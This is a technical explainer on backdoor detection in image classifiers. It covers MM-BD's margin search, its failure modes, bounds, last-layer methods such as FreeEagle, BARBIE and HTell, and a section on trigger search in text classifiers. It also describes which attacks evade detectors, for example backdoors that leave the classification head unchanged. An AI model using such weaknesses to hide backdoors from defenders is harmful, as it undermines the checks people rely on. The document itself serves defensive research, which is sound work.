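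The maximum logit also doesn't measure how much the other classes are suppressed. Maximising the logit and then measuring the margin at the resulting picture can still underestimate the maximum margin, because the search ignores the other logits. In the two-pixel network, a search for the highest *g*₁ would raise *x*₁ to 1 but leave *x*₂ at 0.6, because *x*₂ has no effect on *g*₁. The margin at (1, 0.6) is 4 − 2.2 = 1.8, but the true maximum is 3.

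Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes. When they maximised the logit for "plunger", the logit for "drumstick" rose to a similar level, possibly because the two objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" was small. Many classes in a large collection have a close neighbour, so maximising the logit gives many small margins. A class without a close neighbour can look like an outlier even though the network has no backdoor.

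Maximising the margin avoids this because features that raise both logits equally do not increase the margin, so the search has to find features that distinguish a plunger from a drumstick. In the same network, most classes had fairly large maximum margins, so the classes without close neighbours stood out less. The comparison comes from a single network, but the reasoning should apply wherever some classes are much more alike than others.

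Yang and colleagues made a broader comparison on CIFAR-10, using a slightly different pair of detectors. One maximised the margin and used the largest margin as its statistic, and the other did the same with the logit. Both included the CSO penalty, which uses a few clean pictures to steer the search away from a class's ordinary features. Across 19 types of attack, the margin version detected more backdoors in 13 and the same number in the other six. The gap was usually small, but for one attack the margin version detected 94% of backdoors and the logit version 46%. That attack brightened one pixel and targeted a single source class. The attacker also added correctly labelled pictures with the trigger so that it would affect other classes less.

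On clean networks, both versions raised a false alarm in 4% of trials. The experiment therefore supports the margin as the more sensitive statistic, but doesn't show the reduction in false alarms that the plunger example suggests. CIFAR-10 may be a poor dataset for finding such a reduction, since it has only ten classes.

### Why the picture need not look like the trigger

If deer is the target class, there is usually no reason for the search to end with a picture of the trigger. The trigger can increase the deer margin, but so can ordinary deer features and anything that lowers the highest score among the other classes.

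In a linear network with a single rival class, the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the image that maximizes it has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. If the trigger is a 3 by 3 patch in a 32 by 32 image, the values of the other 1,015 pixels are also set to 0 or 1. The search may change the patch too, because the attacker may have used intermediate colours that don't maximize the margin.

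A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so fragments of the trigger may raise the margin in several places. Gradient ascent can also exaggerate a faint trigger such as the chessboard. A warped trigger has no fixed pattern to recover.

MM-BD does not assume a trigger type, so unlike Neural Cleanse, it does not produce a candidate trigger. A defender can inspect such a trigger, or paste it onto correctly labelled pictures and train the network on them to remove the backdoor.

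### Running time

Wang and colleagues measured the average time to test one network on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Besides CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Classes | Searches (30 per class) | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 300 | 27 s | 308 s |
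| GTSRB | 43 | 1,290 | 37 s | 413 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,000 | 115 s | 800 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 6,000 | 503 s | 11,227 s |

MM-BD was between 7 and 22 times faster than Neural Cleanse, and on TinyImageNet it took about eight minutes instead of three hours. The comparison favors Neural Cleanse on the two largest datasets, where the researchers limited it to 20 clean images per search to save time. The closest competitor was ABS, which looks for individual neurons that strongly influence one class. It took 50 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 819 seconds on TinyImageNet. Training a CIFAR-10 network took the researchers 35 minutes, so testing it with MM-BD adds little to the total time.

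The amount of calculation is roughly

classes × starts × steps per start × cost of one step,

where one step means running the picture forwards through the network and working back to the pixels. Doubling the number of classes or starts doubles the work. The number of steps depends on the stopping threshold and on how quickly the margin levels off. For example, if every step closed a tenth of the remaining gap to the peak, tightening the threshold from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ would add about 44 steps.

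The measured times don't increase in proportion to the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but took only about four times as long, and GTSRB has four times as many but took barely longer. The researchers used a different network for each dataset, and the one for GTSRB was a MobileNet, which is designed to need little computation. A graphics card can also process many starts at once, so cutting the number of starts may save less time than the formula suggests. Wang and colleagues still found that using fewer starts made the test faster, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

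The number of classes affects running time more for a detector that examines every pair of them. PT-RED, the earlier detector for additive triggers, searches separately for each combination of source and target class, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. PT-RED took 343 seconds on CIFAR-10 and more than 24 hours on CIFAR-100.

Larger pictures also make each step slower. A network with 1,000 classes and 224 by 224 pictures would need five times as many searches as the TinyImageNet network, and each picture would have about 12 times as many pixels. If the time grew in proportion to both, MM-BD would take eight to nine hours on the same card.

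## What a search from random starts can miss

In a deep network, the search can get stuck on a lower peak, which could not happen for class 1 in the two-pixel network because the logits were linear. Each run therefore gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. More starts can raise the bound, but no number of them can prove that it equals the maximum.

### Why the margin has many peaks

A ReLU network is linear in any region of input space where the same neurons are active. Its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron with a positive output weight bends the margin upwards at that point, and one with a negative weight bends it downwards. Together they can produce local maxima and minima.

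Three neurons are enough to cause trouble. Suppose that a picture has a single pixel *x*, between 0 and 1, and that the margin for deer is

*M*(*x*) = 24·ReLU(*x*) − 44·ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + 2800·ReLU(*x* − 0.99).

| *x* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 12 | 2.2 | 30 |

The margin rises to 12 at 0.5, falls to 2.2 at 0.99 and then rises to 30. With small steps, a search that starts below 0.99 ends at 0.5, with a margin of 12. Only starts above 0.99 lead to the true maximum. These starts are the higher peak's basin of attraction and cover 1% of the domain.

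The edges of the domain can also create peaks. Suppose the margin is the sum of |*x* − 0.5| over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, which a network can compute with 6,144 ReLU neurons. Every corner of the domain is then a peak, and there are 2³⁰⁷² corners, or about 10⁹²⁵. These peaks all have the same height, so a search only has to find one of them. Having many peaks is a problem for the detector only if the high ones are hard to reach.

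### What the convergence theorem guarantees

To support their claim that gradient ascent converges from any random start, Wang and colleagues cite a theorem from Sébastien Bubeck's monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014), which deals with minimising a convex function *f*, one that curves only upwards. After *t* steps of projected gradient descent,

*f*(average of the points visited) − *f*(best point) ≤ *RL*/√*t*.

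Here *R* is the radius of a ball around the starting point that contains the whole domain, and *L* limits how steep the function can be. The step size has to be *R*/(*L*√*t*). The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so for a convex function the search approaches the global minimum.

For the theorem to apply to maximisation, the margin would need to be concave, meaning that it curves only downwards. The first line of the proof relies on this when it uses the slope at one point to limit how high the function can be anywhere else. In the one-pixel example, the margin at *x* = 0.7 is 8 and the slope is −20. A concave function with those values could be at most 8 − 20 × 0.3 = 2 at *x* = 1, but the margin there is 30.

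Wang and colleagues try to get around this by arguing that the domain contains closed balls in which the logit is convex and has a local maximum. They presumably mean concave, since a convex function can have a maximum inside a ball only if it is constant there. With that correction, the theorem could support convergence to the highest point of such a ball, which is a local maximum, if the search starts in the ball, stays in it and uses the right step size. It would not cover the rest of the domain or a search that starts outside every such ball. The argument also concerns a single logit, while the search climbs a difference between logits.

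Keeping the highest margin seen during a run is safer than keeping the final margin. The theorem's proof limits the average shortfall over all the steps, so the limit also holds for the best point visited, but not necessarily for the last one.

In their 2023 paper on activation clipping, Wang and colleagues say they generate several maxima per class because maximising the margin is a non-convex problem. Their 2023 paper on overfitting, which used 50 starts per class on CIFAR-10, adds a second reason. Large margins may occur anywhere in the input domain, and a method that removes backdoors may have to reduce all of them, including those below the global maximum. The number of starts matched the number of clean pictures they had for each class and was not based on a study of how many the search needs.

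### The chance of finding a narrow peak

Let *p* be the share of random starts that lead to the highest peak. One start misses it with probability 1 − *p*. The starts are independent, so *N* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Share of starts that lead to the peak | Chance of finding it with 30 starts | Starts needed for a 95% chance |
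|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 3% | 2,995 |

If each random start has a small probability *p* of succeeding, a 95% chance of at least one success requires roughly 3/*p* starts. At *p* = 0.01, going from 30 starts to 50 raises the chance only from 26% to 39%.

Many more starts would be practical on a small network. MM-BD took 27 seconds on CIFAR-10, so if the time grew in proportion to the number of starts, 299 starts per class would take under five minutes and 2,995 would take about 45 minutes. On TinyImageNet, the same numbers of starts would take about 84 minutes and 14 hours.

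The search also has to succeed for every class, because the test compares the classes' maximum margins. If each start has a probability *p* = 0.1 of reaching the highest peak for its class, the chance that 30 starts per class find it for all ten CIFAR-10 classes is (1 − 0.9³⁰)¹⁰, or about 65%. For 200 classes the chance is about 0.02%, so some of the estimates will almost certainly be too low.

But a detector only needs a margin for the target class that is high enough to stand out, not the exact maximum, so *p* can also be the share of starts that reach such a margin. If a quarter of them do, 30 starts will almost never all miss. This may be why so few starts are often enough. Fragments of a trigger can raise the margin in several places, so there may be many peaks that are high enough. MM-BD detected 27 out of 30 chessboard backdoors, which would be hard to explain if only one start in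 a thousand reached a high enough margin.

The defender does not know *p*, and the runs give only limited information about it. Even if all 30 runs end at the same peak, other peaks could have basins that together cover 9.5% of the starts, because 30 random starts would all miss an area of that size about 5% of the time.

If the runs end at different peaks, the defender can estimate the share of starts that lead to unseen peaks with the standard Good–Turing method, which divides the number of peaks reached exactly once by the number of runs. If 12 of the 30 runs ended at a peak that no other run reached, the estimate is 40%. The defender could add starts until this figure was small. With thousands of pixel values, however, nearly every run may end at a slightly different picture, in which case the estimate would stay close to 100% and the defender would never stop. The estimate also gives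 no information about how high the unseen peaks are.

### Low estimates can hide a backdoor or invent one

If the search falls short for the target class, the backdoor can go unnoticed. Falling short for the other classes can cause a false alarm:

| Network | Deer, true maximum | Deer, estimate | Other classes, true maxima | Other classes, estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, target deer | 40 | 14 | 10–15 | 10–15 | Missed |
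| Clean | 40 | 40 | 38–42 | 10–15 | False alarm |
| Backdoor, target deer | 40 | 20 | 10–15 | 5–7.5 | Detected |

In the last row every estimate is half the true value, but deer still stands out. The test can still work when the search falls short by about the same proportion for every class, but it is less reliable when the search comes much closer to the true value for some classes than for others.

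A simple model shows how often luck alone could cause a false alarm. Suppose a clean network has ten classes, and each class has a broad peak of height 12 and a narrow one of height 40 that one start in a thousand reaches. With 30 starts per class, the chance of finding the narrow peak for exactly one class is 23%. That class would have an estimate of 40 and the other nine would have 12, so the clean network would look backdoored.

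Using more starts makes a false alarm more likely at first. With 100 starts per class, the chance that exactly one class gets a high estimate rises to 39%, because the search finds a narrow peak more often but still rarely finds several. The chance drops below 0.1% at about 1,000 starts per class. Real networks won't have such identical peaks, but the model shows that a defender should not expect a few extra starts to reduce false alarms.

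### Evidence from repeated runs

Wang and colleagues give no figures to support their view that the number of starts is not critical, and none for repeated runs on the same network. The error margins on their detection results describe differences between networks, not how much the search varies on a single network. For clean CIFAR-10 networks, for example, they report 86.7 ± 34.0%, where 34.0 is the standard deviation of 26 correct verdicts counted as 100 and 4 wrong ones counted as 0.

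The experiments by Yang and colleagues contain indirect evidence that the random seed can change MM-BD's verdict. For each type of attack, they trained ten networks, ran MM-BD on each with five random seeds, and reported the percentage of correct verdicts among the 50 trials. If the seed made no difference, each network would contribute either 0 or 10 percentage points, and every score would be a multiple of 10. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD scored 82% on all-to-one patch attacks, 76% on all-to-one input-specific attacks and 86% on clean networks, so at least one network in each of these groups must have received different verdicts from different seeds. In total, this is true of 8 of the 19 types of attack.

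The seed affects only MM-BD's starting images, so 30 starts are evidently too few to make every verdict repeatable. How much the verdicts vary seems to depend on the strength of the backdoor. For all-to-one chessboard and single-pixel attacks, all 50 verdicts were correct. Yang and colleagues used about the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked. This probably left some target classes close to the detection threshold, where a small change in one estimate can reverse the verdict. The low poisoning rates cannot explain why verdicts also changed on clean networks.

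Neither group reports how much the estimated margins vary with the seed or the number of starts. A small experiment could measure this. A researcher could record the final margins from several thousand starts on a few clean and backdoored networks, then repeatedly draw 30 of them at random and see how much the largest one changes.

### Where random pictures lie

MM-BD's random starting pictures all lie about 16 from the centre of the domain, which is a plain mid-grey picture. The squared distance of a random pixel value from 0.5 averages 1/12, so over 3,072 values the squared distance from the centre averages 3,072/12 = 256, and the square root of that is 16.

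With so many pixel values, the random differences nearly cancel out, and the standard deviation of a start's distance from the centre of the domain is only 0.13. Almost every start therefore lies between 15.6 and 16.4 from the centre, while the corners are 27.7 away. Each start's average brightness is also close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so no realistic number of starts will produce a dark or bright picture.

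The random starts fall in a thin shell because they are spread evenly over the domain's volume, and nearly all of that volume is in the shell. Photographs take up almost none of the volume, since they have large areas of similar colour and the starts look like static. The average squared distance from a random start to any given photograph is 256 plus the photograph's own squared distance from mid-grey. For a photograph 12 away from mid-grey, that is 256 + 144 = 400, or a distance of 20. The chessboard trigger moves a picture by only 0.46.

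More random starts make the search more likely to find a peak that can be reached from static, but do little to help it find one that can be reached only from something like a photograph. It is not known whether backdoors often have peaks of the second kind. They might, because the network learned its trigger on photographs, and its response to static is a by-product of that training. But gradient ascent can move far from its starting point, and in most of the experiments by Wang and colleagues it reached margins that revealed the backdoor from static.

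### Other starting points and other searches

One remedy is to start some runs from photographs. The search needs no labels, so a defender without pictures for the task could use unrelated ones, resized to fit. This makes MM-BD slightly less convenient, but still more convenient than methods that need clean examples of every class. The defender should use the same pictures for every class, because otherwise the choice of starts could cause a difference in margins. Even then, a set with many animals might lead the search to larger margins for the animal classes.

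Without any photographs, the defender could still vary the starts by adding flat colours, stripes, blurred static, and static with different levels of brightness and contrast. Wang and colleagues used only uniform static for images, so their experiments do not measure how much other starts would help.

A better start does not help if the gradient leads away from the highest peak. At *x* = 0.9 in the one-pixel example, the gradient is −20, so the search moves away from the highest peak at 1. The neuron that produces this peak is inactive at 0.9, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. In a real network, a neuron that responds only when the trigger is almost complete would have the same effect, and the search would follow the gradients from the class's ordinary features instead.

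Simulated annealing is a search method that can leave a low peak by sometimes accepting a change for the worse. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reconstruct triggers when the defender can run a network but cannot calculate gradients. The search starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as altering one pixel of a patch or moving the patch. It keeps every change that makes the trigger more effective on a few clean pictures. It also keeps some changes that make the trigger less effective, but less often as a setting called the temperature falls.

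Popovic and colleagues chose simulated annealing because hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, often gets stuck on poor triggers. They also say it is guaranteed to converge, but the classic proofs require the temperature to fall slowly, in proportion to 1/log *k* after *k* steps. Their temperature falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k* and reaches zero after a fixed number of steps, so those proofs do not apply.

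A defender could also use annealing to search for large margins, but random changes are an inefficient way to explore 3,072 pixel values. A small patch has far fewer values to adjust, but limiting the search to one would require the defender to guess the type of trigger, which MM-BD was designed to avoid.

### Text and other discrete inputs

Gradient ascent requires inputs that can be changed by small amounts. Pixel values are nearly continuous. An image file usually stores 256 levels per value, so rounding the search's final picture changes each value by at most 1/510 of its range. Text can't be changed by small amounts in this way, because there are no intermediate values between two words.

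A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token sequences. *CSO-LLM* compares two ways of searching these sequences for a backdoor in a model that classifies text.

The first is a greedy search over real tokens. It scores every token as a possible one-token trigger and keeps the best 20. It then repeatedly tries adding another token to each and keeps the best 20 results, until the score stops improving by much. The second search uses gradients to directly adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model turns tokens into before processing them.

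With the margin alone as its score, the greedy search found none of the ten poisoned models in any of the four attack settings and flagged all ten clean ones, in tests on a model that sorted questions into seven topics. An example with film reviews, where the trigger was "Tell me seriously" and the target class was "positive", shows why. Among about 30,000 single tokens, "seriously" ranked 830th, behind words such as "effective" and "adept", which make a review sound positive anyway. A search that keeps 20 tokens drops "seriously" in the first round and can recover it only by adding it to a higher-scoring one.

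A more thorough search would not have solved the problem, because the best three-token phrase had nearly the same margin in the poisoned model (0.999) as in a clean one (0.997). These margins are differences between probabilities, averaged over clean reviews, so they cannot exceed 1. MM-BD uses logits, which have no such limit. The experiment therefore shows that this version of the margin fails on text, but not how well a version with logits would do.

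Both searches worked much better with a penalty on the ordinary features of each class. With this penalty, the token search found 9 or 10 of the ten poisoned models in each setting of the seven-topic task and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. The embedding search found 8 to 10 and wrongly flagged two. In a timing test on a smaller model, the token search took 1,400 minutes and the embedding search took 20.

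The faster method can arrive at numbers that are not the embedding of any real token. It can therefore reach a margin that no actual text produces, so its estimate is no longer a lower bound on the maximum over real inputs. The researchers suspect that allowing such embeddings explains the slightly worse detection results.

Wang and colleagues expected gradient ascent to work poorly on categorical data, including language. They suggested, but did not test, a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of inputs and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. Because it would return real inputs, the largest margin it found would be a valid lower bound on the maximum, but like gradient ascent, it could get stuck on low peaks.

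### Why an exact answer is out of reach

The defender could avoid this problem by calculating the true maximum. No efficient way to do so is known, and there is a short proof that finding one would be a major discovery.

The proof uses 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. We can turn any such formula into a ReLU network with two classes:

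1. Use one pixel per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For each condition, let *s* be the sum of its three parts, counting *x* for "true" and 1 − *x* for "false". Add 1 − ReLU(1 − *s*) to the first class's logit. This is never more than 1, and equals 1 whenever the condition holds.
3. For each pixel, subtract ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1). This is 0 if the pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.
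4. Fix the second class's logit at 0.

With 100 conditions, the first class can reach a margin of 100 only if every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition holds. Its maximum margin is therefore 100 if the formula has a solution and lower if it has none. A method that always found the maximum margin could solve every 3-SAT problem, so finding that margin is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve such problems in polynomial time.

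This is a worst-case statement, and trained networks may be easier than networks built to encode logic puzzles. But trained networks are also very large. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has more than half a million ReLU activations.

### Upper bounds

An upper bound on the maximum is easier to calculate than the maximum itself. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which finds the highest and lowest values each part of the network could take and adds up the extremes. In the one-pixel example, the first term is at most 24, the second is at most 0 and the third is at most 28, so the margin can't exceed 52. This bound is higher than the true maximum of 30 because the terms reach their highest values at different values of *x*.

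Splitting the domain makes the bound tighter:

| Part of the domain | Upper bound | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 23.76 | 12 |
| 0.99 to 1 | 30.44 | 30 |

The largest of the three bounds is 30.44, so if the search has found the peak, the defender knows that the maximum lies between 30 and 30.44.

Tight upper bounds on the margins would remove the uncertainty about missed peaks. Suppose the search finds an input with a margin of 30 for deer, and a calculation proves that no other class can exceed 20 anywhere in the domain. Then the true maximum for deer is at least 10 higher than any other, however poor the search was. This would rule out a false outlier caused by low estimates for the other classes, but deer could still have a large margin for a reason other than a backdoor. To rule out a missed peak in a network that looks clean, the defender would need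 tight upper bounds for every class.

The difficulty is the size of the domain. One split can be enough for one pixel, but halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Practical verification tools use tighter calculations than interval arithmetic and choose their splits carefully, but people still mostly use them on tiny regions, for example to prove that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel value of one photograph changes by up to 2/255. In such a region, many neurons are always active or always inactive, so the calculation can treat them as linear.

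Over the whole domain, each pixel value has a range about 64 times as wide, and most neurons can be either active or inactive. Each such neuron adds slack to the bound, and the slack grows from layer to layer. A proof that the margin for truck can't exceed 5,000 would be correct, but it wouldn't help someone compare estimates of 30 and 12.

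## Searching the final layers instead of the input

The margin is hard to maximise mostly because of the layers before the last one. A ResNet-18, for example, turns a picture into 512 numbers (features), and its last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant (the bias). A defender can skip the earlier layers and search directly for the feature vector that gives each class its largest margin.

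### An exact maximum for the last layer

Write *h* for the feature vector, so that the logit of class *k* is *w*(*k*)·*h* + *b*(*k*), and suppose that every feature lies between 0 and some limit *U*. The maximum margin of class *c* is then the answer to this problem:

maximise *m*, subject to

(*w*(*c*) − *w*(*k*))·*h* + *b*(*c*) − *b*(*k*) ≥ *m* for every other class *k*,

0 ≤ *h*(*i*) ≤ *U* for every feature *i*.

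Each constraint in the first group requires class *c* to beat one rival by at least *m*, so the largest possible *m* is the maximum margin. The problem is linear in *h* and *m*, so it is a linear program, and standard software can find its global maximum, up to rounding. With 512 features and ten classes, the defender solves ten programs, each with 513 unknowns and nine constraints besides the limits on the features. This method is derived from the definition of the margin and is not a published detector, so there are no detection rates for it.

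The two-pixel network can serve as an example if we treat its pixels as features. Gradient ascent went round in a loop when it searched for class 3. The linear program for that class is to maximise *m* subject to

−3*h*₁ + *h*₂ ≥ *m* and *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1 ≥ *m*.

Adding a quarter of the first constraint to three quarters of the second gives −0.75 − 0.5*h*₂ ≥ *m*. Since *h*₂ is never negative, *m* can't exceed −0.75, and the point (0.25, 0) reaches that value. A solver automatically finds such a combination along with its answer, which proves that no feature vector gives a larger *m*.

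In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) tested whether language and translation models have tokens that the last layer can never rank first, as with class 3 above. Their program compares the classes in the same way, with features between −100 and 100, but it maximises the radius of a ball of feature vectors that all select the token. They found such tokens in 13 of 150 models. The exact method was slow above about 1,000 classes, but most image classifiers in this field have fewer.

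The linear program can also provide the upper bound on the margin that is hard to get in input space. If its limits allow every feature vector the network can produce, no image can give the class a larger margin than the maximum the program finds.

### What the last layer can't show

That bound may be very loose, because the program's solution can be a feature vector that no image produces. With 512 features and ten classes, some optimal vector always has at least 504 features at exactly 0 or *U*. Features in a real network are correlated, and the earlier layers may be unable to produce such a combination. The program might then give frog a huge margin that no image can reach, and a backdoor targeting deer would no longer stand out.

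The limit *U* is also a problem, since ReLU features have no natural maximum. If all the biases are zero, doubling *U* doubles every class's maximum margin, so the comparison between classes stays the same. With nonzero biases, the choice of *U* can change which class has the largest maximum margin.

A more basic difficulty is that the backdoor may be in the earlier layers. If those layers map an image of a frog with the trigger patch to the features of an ordinary deer, the last layer can classify it as a deer without any unusual weights. The linear program gives the same result for two networks with identical last layers, even if only one has a backdoor.

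Many backdoors change the last layer, though not always in the same way. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined CIFAR-10 networks with various triggers in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. In some networks, the target class had unusually large weights. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, it had the largest bias instead, and in others only part of the weight distribution looked unusual. Their detector, DFBScanner, combines several such measurements. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored networks, it detected 97.17% of backdoors with 0.95% false alarms and took about a millisecond per network.

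Inspecting the weights of earlier layers has worked less consistently. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares early-layer weights with the direction in feature space that the last layer associates with each class. In transformers, a newer type of image classifier, this easily exposed triggers that warp the image but did not work at all for patches.

### Searching from the middle of the network

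Two detectors split the network near the middle so they can also examine some of the layers before the last one. Both search for activations at the split instead of constructing an input image.

*FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a random vector for each class and uses gradient descent to adjust it so that the network's final layers confidently classify it as that class. The search minimises the cross-entropy loss plus 0.005 times the length of the vector, and keeps the vector's values from going below zero if the final layers take their input from a ReLU. FreeEagle does this twice per class and averages the two vectors.

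The method then compares the probabilities of the other classes. The vector for frog should give nearly all the probability to frog, but if the vectors for frog, truck and ship all give deer an unusually high probability, then deer is probably a backdoor target. Fu and colleagues reason that the later layers of a backdoored network must give the trigger priority over the source classes' features, and that this slightly raises the target's probability even without the trigger. The difference can be as small as 0.01 for the target against 0.00001 for another class.

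On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle detected 98% of patch backdoors that worked from every class and 71% of those that worked only from some classes, with false-alarm rates of 3% and 5% respectively. With one threshold for all the datasets, networks and attacks in the paper, it detected 65% of backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 4%.

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) finds two vectors for each class. The "ordinary" vector makes the network confident in the class, much as in FreeEagle. The search for the "isolated" vector also lowers the network's confidence in the other classes. BARBIE then mixes the isolated vector of one class with the ordinary vector of another and measures how much of the ordinary vector is needed to change the prediction. For example, if a mixture of the isolated deer vector and the ordinary frog vector is classified as a frog only when it is at least 70% frog, the score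 for that pair is 0.7.

A high score means that the deer class is hard to override, as expected if a strong trigger feature supports it. Input-specific triggers instead give the target class unusually low scores. BARBIE therefore compares the scores, their averages and their distribution with the normal ranges in a set of clean networks, and treats a deviation in either direction as suspicious.

The isolated vector resembles MM-BD's objective because both reward a class for scoring above the others. On CIFAR-10, adding it to the ordinary vectors raised the average detection rate from 41% to 97%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a backdoor suppresses other classes as well as boosting its target.

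The position of the cut matters for both methods. Fu and colleagues advise against cutting close to the output, because the backdoor might act entirely before that point, or close to the input, where the network has not yet extracted the trigger's features. They tested the first risk on traffic signs by confining the backdoor to the layers before the cut. FreeEagle's detection rate fell from 99% to 44%, but the attack worked only about 5% of the time, so it seems hard to fit a whole backdoor into the early layers. With an early cut, the layers after it are no longer linear, so the maximum can't be found exactly and the search can again end at a local maximum.

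### HTell: random feature vectors

HTell, described by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, replaces the search with random feature vectors. It feeds them into the network's head (its last layer or last few layers) and checks whether one class gets more than its share of the responses. A backdoor's target class should get more because the backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the network assigns to that class.

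1. Run 32 pictures of random static through the earlier layers and record the range of the features.
2. If the features are never negative, as after a ReLU, draw random vectors with every entry uniform between 0 and 1. If they can have either sign, draw the entries from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest feature recorded. A few architectures need an exception to this rule.
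3. Feed the vectors into the head and convert the logits to probabilities.
4. Average each class's probability over all the vectors. For one architecture, PreactResNet-18, take the square root of the sum of squares instead.
5. If the largest result exceeds a threshold set for that architecture, report a backdoor with that class as its target.

For a head with a single linear layer, uniformly distributed vectors give each class an average logit equal to its bias plus half the sum of its weights. If the weights for deer average 0.02 more than those for frog over 512 features, and the biases are equal, the deer logit is on average 0.5 × 512 × 0.02 ≈ 5.1 higher, which gives deer about 99% of the probability between the two. With normally distributed vectors, the average logit is just the bias, but a class with larger weights has more variable logits and so more often wins by a wide margin. With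 either distribution, HTell can detect both large weights and a large bias.

HTell measures a class's typical response, whereas the linear program would find the most extreme one. Yu and colleagues also tried scoring each class by its largest logit over the random vectors. This detected 84% of backdoors with 13% false alarms, compared with 99% and 5% for the average probability. However, the largest logit over a sample of random vectors may be far below the true maximum, so this result is weak evidence of how well the linear program would do.

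### The benchmark and the comparison with MM-BD

The HTell benchmark has more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean networks, covering four datasets, 14 architectures and 21 types of attack. On the main test set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell identified 99.03% of the backdoors, missing 47, and raised false alarms on 9 clean networks (2.11%). HTell took 12.69 milliseconds per network.

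HTell needs no images, but unlike MM-BD, it needs other networks to choose its probes and thresholds. Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean networks and 485 backdoored ones for this purpose.

The slower detectors would have taken too long on the full benchmark, so the researchers compared them on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. The table includes DQ, an older detector that compares only the classes' average weights in the last layer.

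| Detector | Backdoors detected | False alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 98.96% | 1.72% | 12 ms |
| BARBIE | 87.85% | 59.05% | 102 min |
| DQ | 57.78% | 15.51% | 0.2 ms |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 min |
| FreeEagle | 35.04% | 12.5% | 9 min |

MM-BD did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues used the official code and adjusted the threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture, so an obviously unsuitable threshold doesn't explain the gap.

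Detection rates varied widely with architecture and dataset. In a separate test with eight kinds of patch on CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 88% of the backdoors in EfficientNet networks but only 6% in GoogLeNet networks, and it raised false alarms on half of the clean GoogLeNet networks. For ResNet-18, it detected 25% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on traffic signs. The poisoning rate had no consistent effect. When it rose from 1% to 10%, detections fell from 5 of 16 to 1 of 16 for ResNet-18 but rose from 1 to 6 for ResNet-34. The paper doesn't establish why MM-BD did so badly, but its results suggest that a detection rate measured on one architecture may not hold on another.

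BARBIE's false-alarm rate was at most 3.65% on the four main datasets in its own paper but 59% in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, who attribute the increase mainly to their greater variety of clean networks. HTell's error rates could well also rise on networks from elsewhere, because the same team used the same software to train both the test networks and the networks used to set HTell's thresholds.

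### Where HTell fails

Detection depends heavily on the distribution of the random vectors. On ResNet-18, detection fell from 99% to 81% when the vectors were normal instead of uniform, and on EfficientNet it fell from 97% to 63% when they were uniform instead of normal. The method therefore needs to be calibrated for each new architecture.

HTell also relies on a single class standing out, which may not happen in clean-label or all-to-all attacks. For these attacks, Yu and colleagues compare the responses of all the classes with the average pattern in clean networks. This variant detected 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors, with 3 false alarms on 30 clean networks, and 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors. The variant can detect that a network has a backdoor, but it can't identify the target class.

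As expected from the linear program, HTell misses most backdoors if the attack leaves the head unchanged, and such attacks reduce the network's accuracy very little. Feeding the random vectors into the network one block earlier restored the detection rate to about 90%, even without recalibration.

HTell did much better when the backdoor was in a pretrained encoder, a network that turns pictures into features for other people to build classifiers on. The user trains a new head on the backdoored features, using clean pictures. HTell detected 119 of 120 such classifiers with no false alarms on 60 clean ones, while MM-BD detected 7 and raised 7 false alarms. So a backdoor in the earlier layers can still affect a head trained afterwards. But Yu and colleagues don't report how many different encoders they used. If there were only a few, the threshold may partly reflect differences between those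 particular encoders, and may not separate backdoored from clean networks as well in general.

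## Deciding whether the largest margin is abnormal

HTell compares a network with thresholds set using hundreds of other networks. A defender using MM-BD has no other networks for the task and can only compare the classes of one network with each other. Some class always has the largest margin, even in a clean network, so the defender has to decide whether that margin is larger than chance would explain.

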